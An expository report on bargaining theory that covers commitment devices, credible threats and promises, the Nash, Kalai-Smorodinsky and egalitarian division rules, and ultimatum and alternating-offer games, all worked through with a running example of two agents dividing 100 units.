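# Bargaining Rules and Commitments for Avoiding Mutual Threats

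## The bargaining problem, threats and commitments

A bargaining problem arises when two agents can both gain from an agreement but have to settle how to divide the gain. The agents may be people, firms, governments or computer programs. For example, a union and an employer both lose from a strike but want different wages. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies what division such agents will or should reach, and why they sometimes fail to agree. The outcome depends largely on what each side can commit to doing before negotiations end.

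This report uses the same small example throughout. A and B can share 100 units if they agree on how to divide them, and each gets 0 if they don't.

An agent's payoff, or utility, is a number that represents how much the agent values an outcome. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, followed John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in deriving these numbers from choices between gambles. If an agent is indifferent between 50 units for certain and an even chance of 100 or nothing, then its payoff from 50 units is halfway between its payoffs from nothing and from 100. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, since doubling all of A's payoffs or adding ten to each would not change any choice A makes. We therefore cannot tell from the payoffs alone whether A gains more from a deal than B does. For simplicity, we assume for now that each agent's payoff equals the number of units it receives.

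The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs that some agreement could produce. Here it is the triangle of all pairs (x, y) in which neither number is negative and the two add up to 100 or less. It includes wasteful agreements such as (30, 30) and gambles such as a coin toss between (100, 0) and (0, 100), which has an expected payoff of 50 for each agent. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the agents get if they reach no agreement, here (0, 0). Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, describes the whole problem with a set S of feasible payoffs and a status quo point s. The Pareto frontier is the part of the feasible set where no agent can gain without the other losing. Here it consists of every pair that adds up to exactly 100, such as (60, 40). It excludes (30, 30), where both agents could still gain.

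To predict which of those pairs the agents will choose, game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a strategy for each player such that no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) explains why: the players could not all believe a prediction that failed this test, because at least one of them would then prefer to do something else. The test excludes very little in the case of the 100 units. Suppose A and B each write down a demand at the same moment, and each receives its demand if the two add up to 100 or less, and nothing otherwise. If A writes 60, B does best to write 40, since 41 yields nothing and 39 yields less. If B writes 40, A does best to write 60, so this pair is an equilibrium. The same reasoning supports 90 and 10, or 1 and 99. Even demands of 100 each are an equilibrium, because neither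 agent can get anything by lowering only its own demand.

### The power to bind oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described the same problem without equations. He observed that in any division that both sides prefer to no agreement, at least one party would have settled for less, and the other knows it, so the logic of the situation offers "no resting place". He looked to tactics to explain the outcome, above all the tactic of giving up some of one's own freedom to choose.

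His main example is a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. If the buyer announces that he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, he would now gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would walk away, and the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

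A can do the same with the 100 units. Suppose A deposits 95 units with an outsider and loses them if it accepts a share below 90. Accepting 89 would leave A at minus 6, which is worse than the 0 it gets from no deal, so B has to choose between 10 and nothing. A deposit of 50 would be too small, because A would still gain 10 by accepting 60, and B could count on that. The penalty has to exceed what the agent would gain by backing out, a condition that Schelling (1980) worked through in *The Strategy of Conflict*.

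A commitment device is anything that binds an agent to a later action or policy, such as a contract, a deposit or readable program code. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev describes others in his lecture notes, *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* (2005). An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat. A president can leave ratification to a more hawkish legislature, which is less tempted to concede. A leader who stakes his reputation on a demand can still back down, but doing so would damage that reputation.

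The value of a commitment device depends first on who can see it. If B never hears of the deposit, A gains no leverage but still faces a penalty for any sensible compromise. A pledge of reputation also needs publicity, because A can back down without harming its reputation if nobody outside the negotiation learns what it demanded and what it accepted.

A commitment's strength also depends on who can undo it. Schelling pointed out that the seller of the house could offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet, adding that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will win nothing. If the third party agrees, the bargaining range returns to what it was before the bet. This is harder for the seller to arrange if the buyer has bet with many people at once, or with a third party whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

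Finally, a commitment can be unconditional or conditional. A's deposit is unconditional because it fixes A's demand at 90 whatever B does. With a conditional commitment, A's action depends on what B has committed to. For example, A might bind itself to accept 50 if B has done the same, and to walk away otherwise. Programs that read each other's code before acting can make such conditions exact. Schelling made a broader distinction between fixing a course of action and fixing a course of reaction.

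If anyone could make a binding demand at will, the first to do so would get nearly everything, unless the other side had already bound itself to an incompatible demand, in which case there would be no deal. Real commitment devices work less consistently. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he thought of the idea in graduate school and then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. His published evidence consists of similar cases, such as union officials who stir up their members before wage talks until the officials could not settle for less than $2 an hour and keep their posts. He conceded that an observer can seldom tell whether negotiators use the tactic by calculation, by intuition or by accident.

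### Threats, warnings, promises and refusals

A's deposit commits it to refusing to trade, which at worst leaves B with 0, the same as if A had never turned up. In the basic example, neither agent can do anything worse to the other. Nash built that restriction into his 1950 model by assuming that neither side could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent.

A threat requires a further power, the ability to harm the other agent. Suppose A can use up 5 of its own units to destroy 30 that B already owns. A declares that it will do so unless B gives up the whole 100 and also hands over 10 units of its own. A could not get those last 10 by refusing to trade, since B would rather have 0 than minus 10. From here on, a threat means a declared policy of harming another agent unless that agent concedes, where the threatener gains nothing from the harm or takes a loss. Schelling defined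 it a little more narrowly, as a declaration that one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. The wider definition also covers cases where the threatener loses nothing by doing the harm.

A warning concerns something the speaker would want to do anyway. In Schelling's sense, telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, while telling him that you will shoot is a threat. Suppose that without a deal, A would profit by selling its goods in B's home market, which would leave B with a payoff of −30. That was already B's payoff at the disagreement point, so A's warning only corrects B's estimate of it. Both may gain from the warning, since B might otherwise have let the deal fail by mistake.

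A promise benefits the other side. If B has to do its part of the work before the 100 units exist, A may need to promise B 50 of them, even though A would later do better to keep them all. Schelling noted that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges, because nobody would lend to a firm without it. B can release A from a promise, whereas a threat would be useless if its target could cancel it. Some situations call for both a threat and a promise. For example, twenty men held up by a robber with six bullets can subdue him without loss if they convince him that they will rush him, but he may not surrender unless they also convince him that they will spare his life.

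All this presupposes a baseline, a view of what B would have had without A's proposal. In both threats and offers, A will bring about some consequence if, and only if, B acts in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry distinguishes them by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with the normal course of events. If that outcome is worse than normal, the proposal is a threat; otherwise it is an offer. The robber makes a threat because anyone who keeps their wallet will be injured, which is worse than what a passer-by normally faces. The travel agent makes an offer because people who do not pay get no holiday, which is normal.

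The word "normal" causes difficulty. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet he has only made them a poorer offer. The course handout *Coercion* (2026) attributes this objection to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who was attacking Robert Nozick's account. Nozick himself raised a harder case, in which a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip one beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what the slave has learned to expect, but a threat if the baseline is how anyone ought to treat him. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. Some later writers let the recipient's preference decide in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that customers would prefer free electricity, so cutting off those who do not pay would then count as coercion.

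The same ambiguity affects the numbers. If A has destroyed 30 of B's units every month for years, an offer to stop in return for 10 units a month would leave B better off than it has come to expect, but most people would still call it extortion. Bargaining theory usually resolves the ambiguity by taking the disagreement point as given, but parties to a real dispute can contest that point and have good reason to.

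### When a threat is credible

Suppose B refuses A's demand for the 100 units and 10 more. A can now do nothing and stay at 0, or spend 5 units to destroy B's 30 and end at minus 5. Carrying out the threat can no longer change B's decision, so a rational agent with no commitment does nothing. Because B can foresee this, B refuses, and A gains nothing from the threat.

Checking for a Nash equilibrium does not reveal the weakness. Suppose A's policy is to destroy the 30 units if B refuses, and B concedes. B has no reason to change, since it would lose 30 by refusing instead of 10 by conceding. Neither does A, because it collects 110 and never has to carry out the threat. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium even though A would not carry out its threat if B refused. Excluding such cases requires checking, at each stage, whether the player whose turn it is would want to follow its plan. Myerson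 credits Schelling's questions about threats and promises with helping to return game theorists to this step-by-step analysis, which they had neglected in the 1950s.

A can make its threat credible by placing a deposit that it loses if it fails to act. Suppose the deposit is 20 units. If B refuses, A loses 5 by carrying out the threat and 20 by not doing so, so it carries it out. B knows of the deposit and gives in, because it would lose 30 by refusing and only 10 by giving in. A gets its 110, recovers the deposit and destroys nothing. The paradox in Schelling's account is that A becomes less likely to have to carry out the threat as it becomes more certain that A would. A deposit of 3 would have failed because A would rather lose 3 than spend 5.

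If B is rational and fully informed, A's threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt A more than B. Schelling was right about this, against the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who held that a threat works only if it would hurt the target more than the threatener. If A would lose 40 units from the destruction, a larger deposit would make it just as certain that A would carry out the threat, and B's choice would be the same. Relative damage does matter once B might make a mistake. Suppose A could have had 50 by ordinary agreement. A then gains on average by making the threat as long as the chance that B ignores it stays below about 52 percent if A would lose 5 from the destruction, and below 40 percent if A would lose 40.

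Courts and deposits can make commitments credible, but relying on courts leaves open what binds the judges. Myerson shows that players' expectations about the future can also provide credibility. Two players first meet in a game where each can gain 20 by turning aggressive, which reduces the other's payoff by 30. They then play a second game with two equilibria, a friendly one worth 50 to each and a hostile one worth 20. If both understand that aggression in the first game will lead to the hostile equilibrium in the second, a player who turns aggressive gains 20 now but loses 30 later, so neither does. The punishment is credible because, once both expect hostility, neither does better by being friendly alone.

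A plain refusal can lack credibility for the same reason as a threat. If B's final offer gives A 40 and refusing it gives A 0, A does better by accepting, so its earlier vow to hold out for 60 seems no more credible than its vow to destroy B's property. The only difference is that if A does hold out, B ends up no worse off than at the disagreement point.

The target of a threat can also use commitment, provided it commits before the threatener does. In one of Schelling's examples, a traffic officer writes the licence number on a numbered, unerasable ticket before speaking to the driver, so nothing the driver says can change the outcome. If the target commits after the threatener has bound itself, the damage becomes certain.

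### One device, several uses

A deposit works the same way whatever commitment it backs. A can extort B by staking 20 units on destroying B's property unless B pays. A can demand a greedy share by staking 95 on refusing anything below 90. A can also protect an equal division against a greedy B by staking 55 on refusing any share below 50 and promising to accept 50 whenever B offers it. Making commitments easier therefore strengthens all three. Abolishing commitments would take them away from extortionists, but it would also remove the promises that agreements depend on whenever one side has to perform first.

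An agent that wants to bind itself only to a fair division must specify which division is fair. If two agents in equal positions divide 100 units, and each agent's payoff equals the number of units it receives, 50 each is hard to dispute. But if one agent values the units differently, or can gain more from the deal than the other, equal shares no longer produce equal gains in payoff. The two agents may then bind themselves in good faith to different divisions.

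## How the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules choose a division

A bargaining rule is a formula that picks one pair of payoffs from a feasible set, given a disagreement point. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that such a formula can be used to predict what rational negotiators will agree on, which is how Nash understood his own rule, or to recommend a compromise, as an arbitrator would. An agent that wants to bind itself to a fair division needs a recommendation, but it also has to predict whether the other side will accept it.

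Nash began with axioms, conditions that any reasonable rule should meet, and proved that only one rule meets them all. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced one of his axioms and arrived at a different rule.

### Nash's axioms and the product rule

The efficiency axiom requires a rule to choose a pair on the Pareto frontier, so that no available gain is left unused. The symmetry axiom requires equal payoffs if swapping the two agents leaves the problem unchanged. Nash took this axiom to express equal bargaining skill. These two axioms alone determine how to divide the 100 units in the basic example. Swapping A and B leaves the feasible set unchanged, so their payoffs must be equal, and only (50, 50) is both equal and efficient. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, points out that Nash's other two axioms matter only when the frontier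 has a different shape.

Independence of utility scale means that the division cannot depend on the scale we use to express payoffs. If we double all of A's payoffs, for example, A should still receive the same number of units.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires a rule to keep its choice when other options are removed. If a rule picks (50, 50) from a large feasible set, it must still pick (50, 50) after some other pairs are taken away. Nash argued that two people who would settle on a bargain with every option open should also be willing to agree in advance to ignore some of the options they would have turned down. Kıbrıs prefers the name "contraction independence" because critics dispute whether the missing alternatives are irrelevant.

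The only rule that satisfies all four axioms chooses the feasible pair (u1, u2) that maximises

(u1 − d1)(u2 − d2),

where d1 and d2 are the payoffs at the disagreement point, and neither agent may get less than that. With the 100 units, the product is 2,500 at (50, 50), 2,400 at (60, 40) and 900 at (90, 10).

Nash illustrated the rule with two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap goods but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each values every item at some number of points. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives up everything except the box and Jack gives up everything except the hat. Bill then gains 12 points and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill also kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, for a product of 56. Doubling all of Jack's point values would raise his gain to 10, but the same trade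 would still have the largest product.

To prove that the axioms lead to this rule, Nash first rescaled the payoffs so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the pair with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible pair can then add up to more than 2. If one did, the agents could agree on a gamble that gives that pair with a small probability and (1, 1) otherwise. If the probability were small enough, the product of their expected payoffs would exceed 1, which is impossible because (1, 1) has the largest product.

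Next, Nash drew a square large enough to contain the feasible set, with one side along the line where payoffs add up to 2. The square looks the same when the agents swap places. If it were the feasible set, efficiency and symmetry would require (1, 1). The real feasible set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), so independence of irrelevant alternatives requires (1, 1) there too. Undoing the rescaling turns (1, 1) back into the pair with the largest product in the original payoffs.

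The proof also shows that any move away from the Nash solution that raises one agent's gain by 10 percent must lower the other's by at least 10 percent, since no rescaled pair adds up to more than 2. The rule therefore weighs one agent's gain against the other's loss in percentages, which do not depend on the scale of either agent's payoffs.

Without the symmetry axiom, the remaining axioms allow a family of weighted rules, which raise each agent's gain to the power of that agent's weight before multiplying. If A's weight is two-thirds and B's is one-third, A gets 66.7 of the 100 units. Economists use these weights to represent unequal bargaining power, though the axioms give no basis for choosing them. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, notes that efficiency can also be replaced by the milder condition that both agents gain something from the deal. Together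 with independence of scale and of irrelevant alternatives, this condition leads to the same weighted family.

### The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule starts from what each agent could hope for. An agent's ideal payoff is the most it could get from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than at the disagreement point. The two ideal payoffs together form the ideal point (a1, a2), which is usually not feasible. The rule chooses the pair on the Pareto frontier where

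(u1 − d1) / (a1 − d1) = (u2 − d2) / (a2 − d2),

so each agent gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. On a graph, this is where a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point leaves the feasible set.

In the basic example, the ideal point is (100, 100), and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each agent 50, as the Nash rule does. The two rules agree whenever the feasible set is a triangle with corners at the disagreement point and each agent's best outcome. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* describes these triangles as the simplest bargaining problems.

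Now suppose that B can use at most 50 units, perhaps because it has nowhere to store more. A could still get 100, so the ideal point is now (100, 50). The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule therefore gives A twice as much as B, or about 66.7 units for A and 33.3 for B. The Nash solution stays at (50, 50), because the limit removes only pairs in which B gets more than 50.

A could complain that (50, 50) gives B the most it could get from the deal, while A gets only half of its own maximum. B could reply that neither side expected to choose the lost options. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) summarises the usual objection to Nash's axiom, which is that removing options can change the balance of bargaining power considerably, and the axiom prevents a rule from responding.

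How to resolve this disagreement depends on whether the lost options gave B bargaining power. If B never had a serious prospect of getting more than 50, losing those options should not reduce its share. But if A originally settled for 50 because B might have held out for 80, the storage limit weakens B's position, and a rule meant to predict real bargaining should give B less.

### When more options leave an agent worse off

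Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence of irrelevant alternatives with a monotonicity axiom. If the feasible set grows but the most that A could get stays the same, the axiom requires that B get no less than before, and likewise with the agents reversed. The Nash rule violates this axiom.

In this example, the feasible set S has corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0), and a larger set T has corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0). A's payoff comes first in each pair. In both sets, the disagreement point is (0, 0) and each player's ideal payoff is 1. For any payoff to A strictly between 0 and 1, B's best available payoff is higher in T than in S. If A gets 0.9, for example, B can get at most 0.3 in S but 0.73 in T.

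The product of the payoffs is largest at (0.75, 0.75) in S and at (1, 0.7) in T, so the Nash rule gives B less in T even though B's opportunities are better there. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each agent 0.75 in S and about 0.77 in T.

This matters if the agents can influence which options exist. If B expects the Nash rule to apply, B would do better by stopping anyone from discovering the extra options in T, even though those options could make both agents better off. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, B has no such reason to block them.

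A supporter of the Nash rule can reply that moving from (0.77, 0.77) to (1, 0.7) raises A's payoff by 30 percent and lowers B's by only 9 percent. Refusing that exchange also leaves one player worse off, in this case A. Neither rule can avoid the conflict, because only the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule satisfies both monotonicity and Nash's other axioms.

The proof resembles Nash's. We rescale the payoffs so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is then some pair (k, k). A smaller feasible set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (k, k) and (0, 1) stays the same when the agents swap places, so efficiency and symmetry require the rule to choose (k, k) from it. The original feasible set contains this smaller one and has the same ideal point, so by monotonicity neither agent can get less than k. Since (k, k) is on the original Pareto frontier, no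 other feasible pair gives both agents at least k, and the rule must choose it. As Kıbrıs reports, Roth later noticed that the proof needs monotonicity only for expansions that leave the whole ideal point unchanged, as in the move from S to T.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can still leave an agent worse off after an expansion that raises the other's ideal payoff. When B can use at most 50 units, A gets 66.7. If B finds more storage and can use all 100, A's share drops to 50. A would then have reason to prevent B from finding the storage, whereas under the Nash rule A's share would be 50 either way.

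### Equal gains and comparable payoffs

Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, developed a family of rules that keep the agents' gains in a fixed ratio. A one-to-one ratio gives the egalitarian rule, which selects the largest feasible equal gain for both agents. This rule satisfies a stronger form of monotonicity, under which no agent ever loses when the feasible set grows. In the 100-unit example, it gives (50, 50) whether B can use 50 units or 100.

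But equal gains mean something only if we can compare one agent's payoffs with the other's. Suppose we double the numbers on A's scale, so that A's payoff from each unit is 2. The egalitarian rule then gives A 33.3 units and B 66.7, for a payoff of 66.7 each. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules would still give each agent 50 units.

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, traces this difference to two views of what payoffs are. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules treat them as numbers that describe only choices between gambles, while the egalitarian rule treats them as measuring something concrete, such as willingness to pay. Comparing payoffs between agents may be easy if two companies are dividing a profit in dollars, but it is much harder if one agent wants money and the other wants a treaty.

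The egalitarian rule can also waste units. If B can use only 30, the rule gives each agent 30, even though A could have 70 without reducing B's share. The rule satisfies only a weak form of efficiency, which excludes pairs where both agents could gain but allows those where one could gain without the other losing.

Giving A the spare 40 units would not fix this. A would then get 70 when B's limit was 30 but only 50 once the limit was removed, which breaks strong monotonicity. No rule can combine full efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity, because efficiency requires A to get at least 70 when B can use only 30, while efficiency and symmetry together require A to get 50 when there is no limit.

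### Attitudes to risk

So far each agent's payoff has equalled the number of units it receives. Suppose instead that B's payoff is ten times the square root of its units. B then values 100 units at 100 and 25 units at 50, so it would accept 25 units for certain in place of a coin toss between 100 units and nothing. Economists call such an agent risk-averse.

The Nash rule now gives A 66.7 units and B 33.3, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives A 61.8 and B 38.2. Kıbrıs derives the same proportions for a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join it. He also cites a general result by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler that, under both rules, an agent does better when its opponent becomes more risk-averse.

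This is plausible as a prediction, since an agent that fears a breakdown will concede more to avoid one, but it is harder to defend as a recommendation. An arbitrator would have to explain to B why it should get only a third of the units because it dislikes gambles. The arbitrator could point out that B values its 33.3 units at 57.7 out of a possible 100, so B gets more than half of its ideal payoff. B may still think that the two sides should divide the units themselves fairly.

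The table shows how many units A and B receive in each case. In the last row, A's payoff is twice the number of units it receives.

| Case | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, payoffs equal units | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| B can use at most 50 | 50 / 50 | 66.7 / 33.3 | 50 / 50 |
| B can use at most 30 | 70 / 30 | 76.9 / 23.1 | 30 / 30 |
| B is risk-averse | 66.7 / 33.3 | 61.8 / 38.2 | 61.8 / 38.2 |
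| A's payoffs doubled | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 33.3 / 66.7 |

Because risk aversion lowers an agent's share, agents have a reason to hide it. Suppose A and B are risk-averse in the same way. If both report this honestly, the Nash rule gives each of them 50 units. But if A claims that its payoff equals its units while B is honest, A gets 66.7 units. Kıbrıs describes a result by Crawford and Varian that, under the Nash rule, each agent does best to claim the lowest degree of risk aversion it can, whatever the other claims. With a single good to divide, both do so and end up with equal shares.

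The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives agents another way to gain by misreporting. If B can use only 50 units but persuades A that it could use 100, its share rises from 33.3 to 50 units. Under the Nash rule, B would gain nothing by hiding this limit. An agent that binds itself to either rule therefore has to specify how it will establish the other side's payoffs.

### Objections to both rules

Peitler argues that neither rule behaves like a rational individual, who should be neither strictly better off nor strictly worse off from randomising over different actions. The Nash product violates this condition. It is zero if either A or B gets all 100 units, but 2,500 if a coin toss decides which of them does, because each then expects 50. A defender of the rule could answer that a coin toss is fairer than giving everything to one side, and that a compromise between two agents need not resemble one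 agent's choice.

Peitler prefers the relative utilitarian rule, which puts each agent's payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1 and maximises their sum. But in the basic example, every efficient division has the same sum, so the rule does not choose between them. Treutlein considers a related method, which scales payoffs by how much they vary across outcomes, and constructs a case in which it leaves one player worse off than with no agreement. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules never do this, because they choose only from pairs that are at least as good for each agent as the disagreement point.

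Another objection is that both rules depend only on payoffs. If two negotiations have the same feasible set and disagreement point, each rule gives them the same solution, even if the agents worked equally hard in one and A did all the work in the other. Kıbrıs lists this as a common criticism of the whole approach. Treutlein raises it specifically about contributions, since symmetry can require equal treatment of agents who bring very different amounts to the deal. An agent that considers effort or need relevant to fairness would have to adjust the rule, for example by using unequal weights.

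### More than two agents

The Nash rule extends easily to larger groups by multiplying everyone's gains together. If three agents with the same preferences share 90 units, it gives each of them 30. Treutlein favours an axiom by Lensberg that can replace independence of irrelevant alternatives here. If one of the three agents takes its 30 units and leaves, and the other two bargain again over the remaining 60, the axiom requires that they each still get 30. Lensberg proved that the Nash rule is the only one that satisfies this axiom along with efficiency, independence of scale and equal treatment of all agents.

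The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule cannot keep all its properties when there are more than two agents. Roth proved that no rule for three or more agents can satisfy efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity together, even if monotonicity is required only when the ideal point stays the same. For example, suppose A and B can share 100 units, and any agreement between them also releases 100 separate units that only C can use. Every efficient agreement gives C its full 100. Now let the group divide all 200 units freely, as long as nobody gets more than 100. Everyone's ideal payoff is still 100, and all the earlier options remain available. But the problem is now symmetric, so an efficient and symmetric rule must give each agent 66.7. C loses a third of its payoff, which violates monotonicity.

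In the original version of this example, the Kalai-Smorodinsky formula gives each agent 50 and wastes half of C's units. Other axioms can still single out the rule for larger groups, but Treutlein finds them more contrived than those behind the Nash rule.

Treutlein also objects to how the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule treats agents who share a goal. Suppose A and B have the same goal, C has a different one, and the three have 100 units to spend. Spending on the shared goal benefits A and B equally. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, they spend 50 units on each goal, as if A and B were one agent. Under the Nash rule, they spend 66.7 on the shared goal, because it counts twice in the product. Treutlein considers this the right answer, since two of the three agents have that goal. But counting the goal twice also means that an agent could gain by splitting itself in two and sending both halves to the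 negotiation. This would be difficult for a person but much easier for a company with subsidiaries.

Smaller groups can also break away under either rule. Suppose A, B and C can produce 90 units together, but A and B could produce 80 without C. If all three get nothing when they fail to agree, both rules give each of them 30. A and B then get 60 between them, so they would gain by leaving and producing 80. Treutlein shows that the Nash solution can be unstable in this way and concludes that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule does no better.

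### Which division is cheapest to sustain

Besides comparing axioms, one can choose between the rules by asking which division a society could maintain as a social norm with the fewest resources, as Tatur does in *On Bargaining Norms as Solutions to Cost–Minimization Problems*. People follow a norm when the penalty for breaking it outweighs what they could gain, and stronger penalties take more resources to maintain, for example because someone has to watch for violations. Such norms can also discourage people from committing in advance to greedy demands, which can prevent an agreement, as long as the penalties apply to those commitments.

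In Tatur's simplest example, two players are making a product worth $1. Before it is finished, either can steal it and sell it for 60 cents. If the norm gives one player only 30 cents, the penalty for theft has to be at least 30 cents to deter that player. If the norm gives each player 50 cents, a penalty of 10 cents is enough. The equal split therefore needs the smallest penalty, whatever the players' attitudes to risk.

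The answer changes if players can try to grab any share of the dollar and risk a breakdown that leaves them with nothing. Suppose first that every grab carries the same risk. A player who grabs might as well grab everything, so the player with the smaller fraction of its ideal payoff is the hardest to deter. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule makes that fraction as large as possible. With the 100 units and a risk-averse B, the Kalai-Smorodinsky division needs a breakdown risk of 38.2 percent to deter both players, compared with 42.3 percent for the Nash division and 50 percent for an equal split.

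Now suppose that the breakdown risk starts at zero and rises with the size of the grab, at a steady or increasing rate. The norm then has to deter small grabs, and how fast the risk must rise depends on the percentage that one more unit would add to an agent's payoff. The Nash rule makes this percentage equal for both agents. At the Nash division of 66.7 and 33.3 units, the risk has to rise by 1.5 percentage points for each extra unit an agent tries to take. The required rise is about 1.6 points at the Kalai-Smorodinsky division and 2 points at an equal split.

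Tatur also shows how much the division that is easiest to enforce can vary across all such systems of enforcement. If both players have the same attitude to risk, only an equal split can be the unique easiest division to enforce. If A's payoff equals its units and B is risk-averse as described above, B can receive anything from about 29 to 50 units under Tatur's formula. This range includes all three divisions just compared.

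Tatur's theorem covers two players and does not establish that real societies settle on the norms that are easiest to maintain. A norm that is easy to maintain also need not be fair. If stealing the unfinished product costs one player 5 cents and the other nothing, the easiest norm to maintain gives 47.5 cents to the first player and 52.5 to the second. Still, the theorem gives a practical reason to prefer one rule over another that doesn't depend on which axioms seem appealing. If people lose the whole deal over any violation, however small, the Kalai-Smorodinsky division is easier to maintain. If small violations carry little risk and large ones carry more, the Nash division is easier.

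### When agents commit to different rules

Suppose A and B each bind themselves to a rule that they sincerely consider fair. If B can use at most 50 units, A might choose the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and refuse anything below 66.7, while B chooses the Nash rule and refuses anything below 50. Their demands add up to 116.7 units, but only 100 are available, so both get nothing. They can also lose everything over a much smaller difference. If B is risk-averse, A might hold out for its Nash share of 66.7 units and B for its Kalai-Smorodinsky share of 38.2, which together exceed the total by less than 5 units.

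A favours a different rule in each of these two cases, each time the one that gives it more. Nalebuff (2019) observes that when two views of fairness lead to different divisions, each side will pick the view that favours it. He faced this conflict when negotiating with a partner 2,000 times the size of his own side. Because the partner could buy ingredients much more cheaply, a deal could save $5 million, and the two sides had to decide how to split it.

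An agent could avoid this bias by committing to one rule for all its negotiations before it knows which problems it will face. It could not then switch to the Nash rule whenever its opponent was risk-averse. But two agents who commit may still choose different rules. If they cannot consult each other first, each has to guess what the other will choose. Treutlein, who studies cooperation without communication, thinks the Nash rule is the better guess, because several plausible sets of axioms and several models of negotiation lead to it. Kıbrıs describes a procedure by van Damme in which each agent declares a rule. Whenever the two rules conflict, the procedure removes each agent's most ambitious options. For a large class of rules, both agents then do best to declare the Nash rule. But they would first have to agree to use the procedure, and an agent that expects to do better under the Kalai-Smorodinsky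 rule has a reason to refuse.

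## Why a single take-it-or-leave-it offer is a fragile way to divide gains

If A and B cannot agree on a rule for dividing the 100 units, they might leave the division to a procedure. The simplest is the ultimatum game, in which A proposes a division once and B either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Rasmusen notes that economists often put such an offer into larger models because it is simple and the division makes no difference to what they are studying. The ultimatum game is a poor guide when the division matters, because small changes to its rules can move nearly all the units from one agent to the other.

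### Solving the ultimatum game

Backward induction solves a game by starting from the last decision. Suppose A and B must divide the 100 units in whole numbers, and each cares only about how many it gets. B decides last and accepts any offer of 1 or more, because that is better than nothing. A can foresee this, so it never needs to offer more than 1. B might also accept 0, since it gains nothing by rejecting, and in that case A can keep all 100.

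These strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means neither agent would want to change its plan at any point in the game, including points the agents never reach.

If we require only a Nash equilibrium, any division is possible. Suppose B's policy is to reject every offer below 40. A then does best to offer exactly 40, and B loses nothing by this policy because it never has to reject an offer. The same reasoning supports an offer of 1 or 99. Subgame perfection excludes nearly all of these equilibria, because if A did offer 39, B would do better to accept.

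The conclusion that A gets almost everything depends on B being unable to bind itself. Suppose B first puts up a deposit of 100 units, which it forfeits if it accepts any offer below 99. A then does best to offer 99 and keep 1. A still makes the only offer and B can still only accept or refuse it, but B now gets almost everything.

As with any commitment device, the deposit helps B only if A knows about it in time. A could therefore protect itself by sending its offer before B can show the deposit.

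### Adding more rounds

Now suppose B can reject A's offer and make a counteroffer, but the delay reduces the 100 units to 90. If A rejects the counteroffer and proposes again, 81 units remain, and the total keeps shrinking by 10 percent each round. From here on, the agents can also divide the units as finely as they like, and an agent that is indifferent accepts.

With two rounds, B makes the last offer and could keep all 90 remaining units, so A has to offer B 90 at the start and keeps 10. With three rounds, A makes the last offer and could keep all 81 remaining units. B would therefore have to offer A 81 of the 90 units in the second round and would keep 9, so A can offer B 9 in the first round and keep 91.

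| Rounds | Last offer | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 10 | 90 |
| 3 | A | 91 | 9 |
| 4 | B | 18.1 | 81.9 |
| 20 | B | 46.2 | 53.8 |
| 21 | A | 58.4 | 41.6 |
| No limit | Nobody | 52.6 | 47.4 |

In every row, A and B agree in the first round, so they lose no units to delay. The shrinking total matters only because it determines what each agent could get by refusing.

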